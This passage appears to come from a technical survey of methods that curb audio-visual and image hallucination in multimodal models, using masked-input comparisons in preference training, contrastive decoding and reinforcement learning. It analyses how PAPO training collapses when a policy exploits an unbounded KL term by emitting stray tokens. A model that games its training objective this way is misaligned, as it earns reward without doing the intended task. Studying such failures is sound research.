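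Giving "frowning" no weight can still be useful. Because the man is angry, the response earns the reward, and plain GRPO would reinforce the invented frown. PGPO removes that direct reinforcement, but it also removes the penalty when a response with an invented frown reaches the wrong answer. GRPO tends to reinforce invented frowns only if they occur mostly in correct responses, and in that case PGPO should do more good than harm. Comparing how often GRPO and PGPO models invent details in correct responses would test this.

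A misreading, such as mistaking a squint for a frown, depends on the photo. MAPO and PGPO would therefore reinforce the error in a response with a correct answer, and CPPO would train the policy to make the word "frown" depend even more on the photo.

One could instead look for descriptive words that do not depend on the input, as MAPO's attention loss does, but a word that does not depend on the photo can still be true. If the text beside the photo had referred to the passenger as "he", the model could have correctly predicted "man" without using the photo. Distinguishing that "man" from "frowning" requires other information about what the photo shows, which annotated cues provide.

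## How is the same comparison used outside reinforcement learning?

Comparing a model's predictions on full and damaged input doesn't require rollouts or rewards. Some researchers build the comparison into training on pairs of better and worse answers. Others leave the model unchanged and use the comparison to correct its output each time it answers. Both groups mostly report results on AVHBench and CMM, the benchmarks of yes/no questions about video and sound, so their methods' effect on hallucination is easier to see than that of most masking methods in reinforcement learning.

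### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of prompts, each with a better response $y^+$ and a worse response $y^-$. The model samples no rollouts and needs no separate reward function. Chaubey and colleagues, who build on DPO, outline why this works. Under reinforcement learning with a reference penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its reward. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring $y^+$ is $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant then cancels, and the loss is

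$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Lowering this loss makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. But the better response doesn't have to depend on the video or the sound, so the model can learn many preferences from the text alone.

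### Noisy video and audio as the worse case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniDPO*, started with ordinary pairs and added pairs in which the response stays the same and the input changes. To make the ordinary pairs, they had an audio model describe each clip's soundtrack and a vision-language model write two answers, one with that description and one without it. The answer that used the description counts as the better one. This gave 9,141 ordinary pairs from 1,076 videos.

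The researchers then added random noise to the video or the audio. If $\tilde x_V$ is the prompt with noisy video, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{vis}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid \tilde x_V)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid \tilde x_V)}\right).$$

A corresponding loss uses noisy audio, and each of the two losses has the same weight as the DPO loss. They train the model to be more confident in the better response when it has the full input. As with PAPO's masked-input KL term, the model can also lower these losses by becoming less confident when the input is noisy.

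OmniDPO applies both losses to every sample, so even when an answer is only about a sound, the visual loss trains the model to become less sure of it when the picture is noisy. That could strengthen the link between images and claims about sounds, which causes cross-modal hallucination.

OmniDPO raised the average F1 score on AVHBench's questions about sights and sounds by 5.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 2.6% for MiniCPM-o 2.6. It also raised performance on CMM by an average of 3.5% across the two models. But when Chaubey and colleagues trained the same models with OmniDPO on their own preference pairs, the average of the two CMM scores rose by at most 0.5 points. OmniDPO may therefore depend heavily on its training data.

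### MoD-DPO treats the two modalities differently

Modality-Decoupled DPO (MoD-DPO), which Chaubey and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, takes account of which modality a question is about. For a question about the video, the answer should change when the video is damaged and stay the same when the audio is damaged. The objective is

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\; & \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\\ & - \beta_{\text{inv}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x_A)\big) + \beta_{\text{sens}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x_V)\big),\end{aligned}$$

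where $\tilde x_A$ is the prompt with damaged audio and $\tilde x_V$ the prompt with damaged video. The last term is the same kind of masked-input KL term as PAPO's. The one before it has the opposite sign and penalizes any change that damaged audio causes. For questions about sound, the two damaged inputs swap places.

To find the best policy, Chaubey and colleagues treat the predictions with damaged input as fixed during each training step. Let $p(y)$ be the policy's distribution over whole responses with the full input, and let $q_A$ and $q_V$ be the fixed distributions with damaged audio and damaged video. Writing out the three divergences and collecting the terms that contain $\log p$ gives

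$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,s(y) - \tau\sum_y p(y)\log p(y), \qquad \tau = \beta + \beta_{\text{inv}} - \beta_{\text{sens}},$$

$$s(y) = r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta_{\text{inv}}\log q_A(y) - \beta_{\text{sens}}\log q_V(y).$$

The first sum is linear in $p$ and the second part is $\tau$ times the entropy of $p$. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s(y) - \tau(\log p(y) + 1) + \lambda = 0$, and therefore

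$$p^*(y) \propto \exp\big(s(y)/\tau\big) = e^{r(y)/\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\;q_A(y)^{\beta_{\text{inv}}/\tau}\;q_V(y)^{-\beta_{\text{sens}}/\tau}.$$

The negative exponent on $q_V$ favours responses that become unlikely when the video is damaged.

This solution is a maximum only if $\tau$ is positive, which means that the weights on the two minimised terms must together exceed the weight on the maximised one:

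$$\beta + \beta_{\text{inv}} > \beta_{\text{sens}}.$$

If $\tau$ is negative, the objective penalizes entropy, and the formula gives the worst policy instead of the best. For example, if two responses have the same $s(y)$ and $\tau = -0.07$, giving each a probability of 0.5 lowers the objective by about 0.05 compared with always choosing one of them. The best policy therefore always gives a single response, even when another is just as good.

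Chaubey and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta_{\text{inv}} = 0.02$ and $\beta_{\text{sens}} = 0.05$, so $\tau = 0.07$ and the condition holds. Their main text once has a plus sign before $\beta_{\text{sens}}$ in the formula for $\tau$, which would make $\tau$ positive for any weights, but the derivation in their supplement gives a minus sign.

### What the damaged inputs change in the loss

As in DPO, one can solve for the reward and put it into the preference loss. Let $\Lambda(z)$ be the log of how many times likelier the policy finds the better response than the worse one, given input $z$, and let $\Lambda_{\text{ref}}$ be the same for the reference model. The loss for a question about the video is

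$$L_{\text{MoD}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \tau\Lambda(x) - \beta\Lambda_{\text{ref}}(x) - \beta_{\text{inv}}\Lambda(\tilde x_A) + \beta_{\text{sens}}\Lambda(\tilde x_V).$$

Training treats the last two terms as constants, so they contribute no gradient of their own. They only scale each pair's gradient, through the factor $\sigma(-m)$. Suppose the policy still equals the reference and $\Lambda$ is 5 for all inputs. Then $m = 0$ and the factor is 0.5. If damaging the video makes the policy favour the wrong response, with $\Lambda(\tilde x_V) = -15$, then $m = -1$ and the factor rises to 0.73. MoD-DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the relevant modality matters, much as PGPO gives more weight to tokens that depend on the image. Unlike OmniDPO, it does not directly reward the policy for making worse predictions on damaged input.

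An extended version, MoD-DPO++, adds a penalty for responses that the reference model finds likely from the text alone. In the printed formula, this penalty is outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training because the reference model is frozen. The code presumably puts it inside.

The researchers generated 18,112 preference pairs from 10,854 videos, often after replacing a video's soundtrack with one from another video. The worse response in each pair uses information from the wrong modality. For example, when the question is whether a chair is making a sound, the better response mentions only a dog panting, while the worse one is yes, with a description of what is visible. Replacing these worse responses with irrelevant ones lowered average accuracy on AVHBench from 80.4% to 77.9%.

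Accuracy also depended on how the input was damaged. Heavy noise gave the best accuracy (80.4%), while setting the input to zero gave 77.0%. Very light noise gave 72.7%, hardly better than the untrained model's 72.1%, because an input that still looks or sounds like the original leaves little difference to measure.

### Results against DPO and OmniDPO

Chaubey and colleagues trained all the methods on their own pairs. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni as percentages, with the AVHBench questions about sights and sounds split by correct answer. According to the supplement, their "precision" and "recall" are the shares of right answers on "yes" and "no" questions.

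| Training | Visible: "yes" questions | Visible: "no" questions | Audible: "yes" questions | Audible: "no" questions | CMM: perception accuracy | CMM: hallucination resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 91.6 | 94.9 | 59.8 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| DPO | 75.4 | 93.3 | 93.5 | 65.9 | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| OmniDPO | 75.6 | 95.1 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 86.6 | 84.7 |
| MoD-DPO | 85.5 | 89.8 | 93.6 | 71.4 | 88.8 | 86.2 |
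| MoD-DPO++ | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 87.2 |

MoD-DPO had clearly higher average accuracy than DPO and OmniDPO across these AVHBench questions and those about whether video and sound match. DPO scored 74.5%, OmniDPO 75.9%, MoD-DPO 79.7% and MoD-DPO++ 80.4%.

The results are less favourable to MoD-DPO++ on questions whose correct answer is "no", where a wrong answer is a hallucination. MoD-DPO++ reduced the share of silent objects that the model claimed to hear from 40% to 27%, but OmniDPO reduced it to 25%. OmniDPO also missed more real sounds, so some of its lower hallucination rate may come from answering "no" more often. MoD-DPO++ made slightly more false claims about sights than the untrained model, but scored higher on visual questions because it confirmed more of what was visible.

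The results for MiniCPM-o 2.6 are better. MoD-DPO++ raised accuracy on the "no" questions from 81.2% to 85.6% for sights and from 66.8% to 76.6% for sounds. Both gains were larger than OmniDPO's, and accuracy on the "yes" questions also improved. On CMM, MoD-DPO++ raised hallucination resistance from 80.4% to 83.6%, compared with 80.6% for OmniDPO.

The training questions follow AVHBench's design, with similar object categories and the same kinds of questions, so the model may have learned the test's format as well as how to perceive better. This affects the gains over the untrained model more than the comparison between methods, since DPO and OmniDPO had the same training data.

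Using either of the two opposite KL terms alone raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on AVHBench to 76–77%, compared with 79.7% for both together. Teaching the model what to ignore therefore seems to help beyond teaching it what to use. The extra passes didn't increase total training computation, because they need no gradients and the model converged in fewer steps. MoD-DPO++ used about half as much computation as DPO.

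### Subtracting a prediction with damaged input

A model can also use the comparison without any training. Contrastive decoding computes two predictions for the next token, one with the full input and one with damaged input, and scores each candidate token $w$ as

$$(1+\alpha)\log p(w \mid x) - \alpha\log p(w \mid \tilde x).$$

Suppose a video shows a guitar that nobody is playing, and someone asks whether it is making a sound. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 with the full input and 0.8 with the sound masked, because without the sound it relies on the picture. With $\alpha = 1$, "yes" scores $0.6^2/0.8 = 0.45$ and "no" scores $0.4^2/0.2 = 0.80$. Rescaling these scores to sum to 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.36, so the answer changes to "no".

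Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) introduced this for images. Jung, Jang and Chung (2025), in *AVCD*, extended it to video with sound. Their method first measures which of the three modalities gets the most attention, which is usually the text. It then masks the most-attended tokens in the video, in the audio, and in both, and combines the results. With equal strength $\alpha$ for video and audio, the score is

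$$(2+2\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{full}} + \ell_{\text{no video}} + \ell_{\text{no audio}} - 2\alpha\,\ell_{\text{neither}},$$

where each $\ell$ is a log-probability. Only the prediction with both modalities masked is subtracted. This takes four passes per token instead of one, but AVCD skips the extra three when the model is already confident (an entropy below 0.6).

On AVHBench, AVCD raised accuracy from 78.0% to 82.0% for VideoLLaMA2 and from 60.0% to 66.8% for video-SALMONN. All the AVHBench accuracies that Jung and colleagues report are multiples of 1/205, which suggests that they used only 205 of the benchmark's 5,302 questions. If so, VideoLLaMA2 gave eight more correct answers with AVCD. The researchers also chose $\alpha$ using 100 samples from the same benchmark.

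Later tests of AVCD gave different results. Chaubey and colleagues found a gain of 3.5 points on AVHBench for Qwen2.5-Omni. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (Ra, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported a gain of 0.1 points for the same model, and a loss of 1.8 points on CMM.

### Adding the evidence the question needs

Relevant Evidence Decoding (RED), which Ra and colleagues released in October 2026, adds support from the right modality instead of subtracting a damaged prediction. The model first reads the question alone and decides whether it needs audio, video, both, the relation between them, or neither. For a question about sound, RED scores each token as

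$$\log p(w \mid \text{audio, video}) + \big[\log p(w \mid \text{audio}) - \log p(w \mid \text{neither})\big],$$

apart from a correction that centres the scores using unlabelled examples. The question itself is part of every input.

Suppose the soundtrack contains a violin but the video shows a guitar. With both inputs, the model gives "violin" a probability of 0.4 and "guitar" 0.6. With audio alone it gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and with the question alone 0.5 each. The scores are proportional to $0.4 \times 0.8/0.5 = 0.64$ and $0.6 \times 0.2/0.5 = 0.24$, so "violin" ends up with a probability of about 73%.

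Ra and colleagues also tested dependence directly by replacing one modality. When they replaced the relevant modality so that the correct answer changed, models answered both versions correctly 59.7% of the time when given only that modality and 44.0% when given both. When they replaced the irrelevant modality, 17.0% of the answers changed although they should have stayed the same. The models can often perceive the evidence, but the other modality interferes.

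For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, RED raised accuracy from 76.2% to 81.9% on AVHBench and from 82.2% to 89.2% on CMM. On average across the models tested, the rate of correct "yes" answers rose from 78.8% to 84.7% and the rate of false ones fell from 23.6% to 19.3%, so the improvement doesn't come from saying "no" more often.

However, withholding the modality that the question doesn't need scores almost as high, at 81.7% on AVHBench and 88.3% on CMM. RED has a clearer advantage on harder questions about music videos, where it scores 40.5%, compared with 37.0% for withholding the modality and 31.9% for the original model.

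RED takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary decoding to produce the first token. In the music-video tests, RED took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary decoding, and AVCD took twice as long. These figures apply to yes/no questions, but RED could add more time to a long description because it needs extra predictions for every token.

### Correcting a finished answer or the model's internal state

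OmniConfess, which Rong and colleagues also released in October 2026, lets the model finish its answer first. It then keeps the words fixed and scores them again with each input channel removed in turn, as PAPO does with its masked image. For yes/no questions, its correction reduces to a simple rule. Let $F$ be the log-probability of the model's answer minus that of the opposite answer. The corrected margin is

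$$\sum_{m\ \text{relevant}}\big[F(x) - F(x\ \text{without}\ m)\big],$$

and the method keeps the answer unless this is negative. If the model says it hears a guitar, and removing the sound makes it more confident, the answer changes to "no".

This rule ignores how confident the model was with the full input, so it can reject a true statement that another modality also supports. If a barking dog is both visible and audible, removing the sound might raise the margin for "yes" from 3.0 to 3.1 because the picture alone is strong evidence. OmniConfess would then wrongly change the answer to "no".

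For longer answers, the method marks tokens whose support seems weak or comes from the wrong channel, and the model rewrites the passages containing them. This adds one scoring pass per channel, plus any rewriting.

On Rong and colleagues' harder subset of CMM questions, OmniConfess raised Qwen2.5-Omni's F1 score from 70.1% to 82.2%, while AVCD lowered it to 69.1%. On AVHBench descriptions, the F1 score rose only from 19.4% to 22.9%. OmniConfess also uses prompts that instruct the model to rely on the evidence and, for CMM, to judge only what is audible. Some of the gain may come from those instructions if the other methods ran without them.

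A third method from the same month, *Omni-Woodpecker* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), edits the model's internal vectors. It has the model identify the modality a question needs, then compares the model's answer from the full input with its answer from that modality alone. If the two agree, it keeps the answer. If they disagree, it runs two more passes, one with the other modality and one with text only, to help locate the source of the conflict.

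From these passes, the program computes two directions in the model's internal state. One represents the relevant evidence, and the other represents competing information and is at right angles to the first. A final pass suppresses the competing direction with a strength of 0.95 and restores some of the missing evidence with a strength of 0.10. Not counting the step that identifies the modality, the method takes two passes when the answers agree and five when the program makes an edit.

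Omni-Woodpecker improved Qwen2.5-Omni by 12.9 points on CMM and 8.6 on AVHBench. It improved VideoLLaMA2 by 4.6 and 3.9 points on the same benchmarks. Gains on four general reasoning benchmarks ranged from 0.7 to 2.3 points. The method is harder to transfer than contrastive decoding because each new model needs its own choice of layers and some new settings.

### Training or correction at answer time?

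Training is done only once. For MoD-DPO++ it took 1.8 hours on eight H100 processors, and the trained model then answers at its usual speed. Correction at answer time needs no preference data and doesn't change the model's parameters, but it makes every answer slower. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, and Omni-Woodpecker needs access to the model's internal state as well. Commercial services may not provide this access.

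Chaubey and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same model and tests. Jung and colleagues created VCD\* by extending VCD to sound using AVCD's formula. The AVHBench columns show averages across the benchmark's three question types, and all figures are percentages.

| Method for Qwen2.5-Omni | AVHBench: accuracy | AVHBench: "yes" questions | AVHBench: "no" questions | CMM: perception accuracy | CMM: hallucination resistance |
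|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 60.5 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| VCD\* | 74.7 | 61.6 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| AVCD | 75.6 | 62.9 | 88.3 | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 80.4 | 74.5 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 87.2 |

MoD-DPO++ had the highest accuracy, but both answer-time methods rejected more false suggestions on AVHBench. Training did better on CMM's "no" questions. AVCD beat plain DPO on AVHBench (75.6% versus 74.5%) and nearly matched OmniDPO's 75.9%, so training on preference pairs isn't always better than answer-time correction.

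Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with VCD and ICT, a method that adjusts the model's internal activations. They found that both helped only slightly on AVHBench and sometimes made results worse, while OmniDPO clearly improved them.

Both comparisons leave out the three newer methods. With Qwen2.5-Omni, RED reached 89.2% on CMM and MoD-DPO++ averaged 88.2%. But the two groups measured different starting scores for the same model (82.2% and 85.5%), so we can't tell from these results which method is better. Neither comparison includes PAPO or OPPO, so we also can't tell whether masking works better in reinforcement learning than in preference training.

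## Why can training on these objectives collapse?

A masked-input KL term has no upper limit. The policy can keep increasing it by making worse predictions when part of the input is missing, and in some training runs it did so until its reasoning was full of unrelated words. Wang and colleagues studied this failure in PAPO and found settings that prevent it. Han and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that OPPO should avoid it, but their argument fails at an important step.

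### A divergence without a ceiling

Suppose the policy gives "frown" a probability of 0.6 with the full image throughout training, and only the probability with the masked image falls. The table shows the KL divergence in nats and the average value of the estimate that Wang and colleagues print, which uses the inverted ratio.

| "frown" with full image | "frown" with masked image | KL divergence | Printed estimate |
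|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.68 | 15.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 | 3.06 | 176 |

The divergence is eight times as large in the last row as in the first, but the model perceives the face no better. If the code uses the printed estimate, the term grows even faster, by a wide margin.

Unlike most training losses, this one doesn't push less hard as the model gets close to the goal. The push on the masked prediction is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities of "frown", which is 0.40 in the first row, 0.58 in the second and almost 0.60 in the third.

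The reward for a correct answer can't exceed 1. With five rollouts per question, the largest advantage is 2, and GRPO's clip function limits what the policy can gain from it in one update. The KL term is outside the clip function, so its effect has no comparable limit.

### What a collapsed model writes

Wang and colleagues compared a collapsed 7-billion-parameter (7B) PAPO model with a GRPO model of the same size. The collapsed model was trained with a KL weight $\gamma$ of 0.02 and no entropy terms. Its responses often began with something relevant to the problem, then drifted into irrelevant text, stray numbers or gibberish.

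To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate responses to Geometry3K problems from 0 to 10 for relevance to the question. A wrong answer could get a 10 if the reasoning addressed the problem. The collapsed model's average rating was about 18% lower than the GRPO model's. The divergence between its predictions with full and masked images also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token.

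The researchers conclude that the model had learned to exploit the KL term by writing unpredictable sequences of tokens. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose the policy writes a stray word that has a probability of 0.001 with the full image and 0.00001 with the masked one. The printed estimate for that word is about 94, compared with 0.90 for a "frown" whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The standard estimate gives 3.6 and 0.43. One stray word can therefore contribute more to the KL term than many useful ones, and training raises its probability with the full image.

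As training collapsed, the reward fell and entropy rose with both the full and the masked image, meaning the policy was spreading its probability over more words. A growing share of tokens also passed the upper clipping limit, which these GRPO runs set at 1.3 times the old probability. Wang and colleagues consider this increase an early sign of collapse.

It is less clear what happened to the KL term. The researchers write that it fell drastically, but it should have risen if the policy was over-optimizing it. In a figure caption, they write that the "loss" fell. Training software usually minimises a loss, so the plotted value may be the negative of the divergence, which would mean the divergence rose.

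### Model size, loss weight and mask ratio

The 3-billion-parameter (3B) model trained safely with a weight of 0.02, but the 7B model collapsed at that weight unless the researchers added some form of regularization. They recommend 0.01 for the larger model when there are no entropy terms. They don't explain why size matters, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

At a weight of 0.04, the 3B model also collapsed. Its average accuracy fell to 34.38%, compared with 47.92% for GRPO. Accuracy fell much more on the general benchmarks (from 51.89% to 31.24%) than on the vision-dependent ones (from 42.97% to 38.31%), which fits a breakdown in the model's writing and reasoning better than a loss of visual ability. Entropy terms could not prevent a collapse at this weight.

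Hiding the entire image made training collapse sooner, probably because the policy can easily recognise a black image and respond to it with poor predictions.

Removing the reference penalty also makes training less stable, because nothing then keeps the policy near its starting point. Without the penalty, PAPO needed entropy terms and a weight of about 0.01 on its masked-input KL term, and a weight of 0.02 led to collapse even with the entropy terms. The 7B model trained with plain DAPO, which has neither a reference penalty nor a masked image, also collapsed, so the masked-input KL term isn't the only possible cause of collapse when the reference penalty is removed.

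### The Double Entropy Loss

Wang and colleagues tried four ways to rescue the 7B run that collapsed at a weight of 0.02. They strengthened the reference penalty, penalized entropy with the full image, penalized entropy with the masked image, or penalized both, which they call the Double Entropy Loss. Penalizing entropy with the masked image alone only delayed the collapse. The other three prevented it, with these average accuracies in percent:

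| 7B model | General benchmarks | Vision-dependent benchmarks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.51 | 54.11 | 58.78 |
| PAPO, stronger reference penalty | 63.14 | 57.03 | 60.42 |
| PAPO, entropy term for full image | 63.34 | 58.36 | 61.12 |
| PAPO, Double Entropy Loss | 63.50 | 59.37 | 61.66 |

A stronger reference penalty restrains every change to the policy, including useful ones, which may be why it produced the smallest gain. The stronger penalty also addresses a possible imbalance in the weights. MoD-DPO's objective has a sensible best policy only if the total weight on the divergences it minimises is greater than the weight on the divergence it maximises. PAPO's usual weights, 0.01 and 0.02 respectively, would not meet this condition.

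The full objective subtracts both entropies:

$$J = J_{\text{PAPO}} - \eta_1 H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \eta_2 H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big).$$

Low entropy with the full image helps because a policy that concentrates its probability on a few words rarely writes the stray words that can inflate the KL term. Low entropy with the masked image prevents the policy from spreading its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary when patches are missing, which could also inflate the term. With about 150,000 tokens, a word the policy is sure of with the full image would then have a divergence of about 11.9.

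However, low entropy with the masked image does not by itself limit the divergence. In the "frown" example, as the masked probability of "frown" drops from 0.2 to 0.02, the policy assigns almost all the probability to another word. The entropy of the masked prediction therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.10, but the divergence more than quadruples.

The way Wang and colleagues compute entropy may solve this problem. They use only the log-probability of the words in the response, not the whole distribution. Penalizing this entropy with the masked image makes "frown" more likely under the mask, which directly opposes the KL term. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the masked-image penalty failed to prevent the collapse on its own, while the full-image penalty succeeded.

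The printed formula also lacks a minus sign, so taken literally it would train the policy towards higher entropy. Wang and colleagues describe the opposite aim, so this is probably a misprint. Yu and colleagues print the same formula for CFPO but say it maximises entropy to keep the policy exploring.

Collapse also depends on the strength of the entropy terms. With both $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ at 0.01, the 7B model collapsed late in training, while raising both to 0.03 or 0.05 prevented this. Average accuracy was 59.35% at 0.01, 61.09% at 0.03 and 61.66% at 0.05. Even the collapsed model beat GRPO's average of 58.78%, but only because it scored 92.5% on the counting test, where GRPO scored 73.9%. On the other eight scores, it averaged 55.2% and GRPO averaged 56.9%, so an average over benchmarks can hide a collapse.

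### Limiting the term in other methods

CFPO's formula sets no upper limit on the divergence, although Yu and colleagues write that the method keeps changes in the policy "strictly bounded by causal necessity". They rely instead on a small weight, sometimes with an entropy term. Their results for the 3B model show how much the safe weight depends on the reference penalty, which GRPO has and DAPO lacks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

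| KL weight | Entropy term | With GRPO | With DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 53.88 | 55.60 |
| 0.01 | No | 54.27 | 57.38 |
| 0.02 | No | 55.30 | 56.37 |
| 0.03 | No | 55.12 | – |
| 0.01 | Yes | – | 58.49 |
| 0.02 | Yes | 55.15 | – |

With GRPO, a weight of 0.02 worked best and the entropy term made little difference. With DAPO, the same weight made the reward fall late in training, and the best run used a weight of 0.01 with the entropy term.

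CFPO may be somewhat more stable than PAPO. Yu and colleagues used CFPO to train a 7B model with GRPO, a weight of 0.02 and no entropy term, the settings at which PAPO collapsed. The model averaged 63.43% over ten benchmarks, compared with 62.30% for PAPO. CFPO may be more stable because it suppresses only some of the connections between the question and the image. If the response can still attend to the unaltered image, as the printed definition suggests, the policy has less opportunity to treat the altered pass as a special case.

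Rezaei and colleagues argue that PAPO's unbounded divergence can easily cause the reward to collapse and makes the method sensitive to its settings. Their method, CPPO, minimises a contrastive loss that can't fall below zero. The loss's effect on training fades once a damaged image clearly changes the prediction.

The policy can still reduce this loss by making worse predictions from damaged images, but making them even worse barely reduces it further. Becoming erratic whenever an image looks unusual doesn't reduce the loss either, because the loss penalizes changes in the policy's predictions caused by a small rotation or colour shift.

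CPPO's accuracy peaked when this loss had a weight of 0.02 and fell gradually at higher weights, with no sudden drop like PAPO's at 0.04. On four benchmarks, the 3B model averaged 37.5% at a weight of 0.01, 38.6% at 0.02, 37.0% at 0.03 and 35.2% at 0.04, compared with 34.7% for GRPO. These results don't prove that the bound prevented a sudden drop. CPPO's runs used only about 2,100 geometry problems, while PAPO's used about 39,000 mixed ones, and the same weight has a different effect on a different loss. CPPO also limits its loss to selected tokens in rollouts with above-average rewards. A run with PAPO's divergence on the same tokens would isolate the effect of the bound.

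MoD-DPO avoids part of the problem in another way, by treating predictions on damaged input as constants during each update. If PAPO did this, the masked probability of "frown" would stay at 0.2 within an update, and the divergence could not exceed $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, even if the probability of "frown" with the full image rose to 1.

### OPPO's argument from information theory

Han and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could in theory increase OPPO's KL term without using the video or sound more, but they argue that this doesn't happen in practice. Their argument starts from mutual information, which they use to measure how much the evidence tokens $E$ reveal about the video $V$ beyond what the sound and text already reveal.

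Let $\tilde x_V$ be the input without the video. Many different videos could accompany the same sound and text. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average of the policy's full-input predictions over all of them. It represents an ideal guess for someone who knows how the policy behaves but can't see the video. Splitting the log-ratio in the KL divergence at $\bar\pi$,

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x_V)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}{\bar\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde x_V)} + \log\frac{\bar\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde x_V)}{\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x_V)},$$

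and averaging gives

$$J_{\text{mask}} = I(E; V \mid \tilde x_V) + \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde x_V)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x_V)\big)\Big].$$

The KL term is the sum of two parts. One is the mutual information $I$, which the researchers want to increase. The other is an approximation gap, which measures how far the policy's guess without the video is from the ideal guess. Neither part can be negative, so the KL term is an upper bound on $I$. Although minimising an upper bound forces down the quantity it bounds, maximising the KL term may widen the gap without increasing $I$.

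Suppose that, for a particular angry voice, half of the speakers frown and half have a neutral face. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | "frown" when she frowns | "frown" when her face is neutral | "frown" without video | Information | Gap | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the face, guesses well | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Uses the face, guesses badly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 1.64 |
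| Ignores the face | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

The KL term is more than three times as large for the policy that ignores the face as for the policy that uses it and guesses well. Reading the face perfectly would give only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information here, so any increase in the KL term beyond that has to come from the gap.

MEP-Bench can't reliably distinguish these cases. A policy that almost never outputs "frown" without the video would tend to answer "no" and score well, even if it reported frowns at random with the video intact.

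### Do shared parameters prevent this?

Han and colleagues reply that the same network makes predictions with masked and full input, so distorting the masked prediction would also damage the full one. They conclude that the policy can increase the KL term only by using the modality more.

This would be a reason to expect some resistance, but not a proof. A network with a single set of parameters can respond very differently to different inputs, and long stretches of zeros are easy to recognise. PAPO is also a counterexample, because its training collapsed even though its full and masked predictions come from one network. Its full-input predictions got worse, as we would expect from the reply, but the policy kept optimising the KL term anyway.

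The researchers also assume that the policy's guess with masked input approximates the ideal guess. They write that the KL term implicitly encourages this and that stable training is evidence for it. But the objective rewards a larger gap between the two guesses, and training can stay stable while that gap grows. One could estimate the gap by pairing the same soundtrack with many plausible videos, averaging the policy's predictions, and comparing the average with its prediction for masked video.

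Han and colleagues also argue that a model can't earn a high cue reward without using the video. They assume that the annotated cues for a modality depend only on that modality. If so, the evidence tokens can't reveal more about the visual cues than they reveal about the video.

The inequality is correct under that assumption, but the conclusion about the reward doesn't follow. The reward measures how closely the response resembles the cues, regardless of how the policy produced it. If most angry speakers frown, a policy can infer the frown from the voice and earn the reward without using the video. The assumption is also doubtful, because the training cues come from a written paragraph about the whole clip. A writer who hears a furious voice may describe an ambiguous face as angry.

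The theory also treats the masked modality as fully removed, while OPPO hides only 70% of it. The formula still holds if $\tilde x_V$ stands for the partly masked input, but $I$ then measures only the information that the hidden parts add to the visible ones. If a woman frowns throughout a clip, the remaining 30% may be enough to show it. The added information would then be close to zero, even though the statement depends entirely on her face. Removing the whole modality would fit the theory better, but it scored lower in the experiments than hiding 70%.

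As evidence for the theory, Han and colleagues show that the cue reward reached a clearly higher level in training when the KL weight was at least 0.008 than when it was 0.006 or less. They attribute this to the KL term, which they say raises a ceiling on the information available for the reward. The result shows that the two parts of OPPO work well together, but not whether the information or the gap grew.

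### How sensitive OPPO is to its weights

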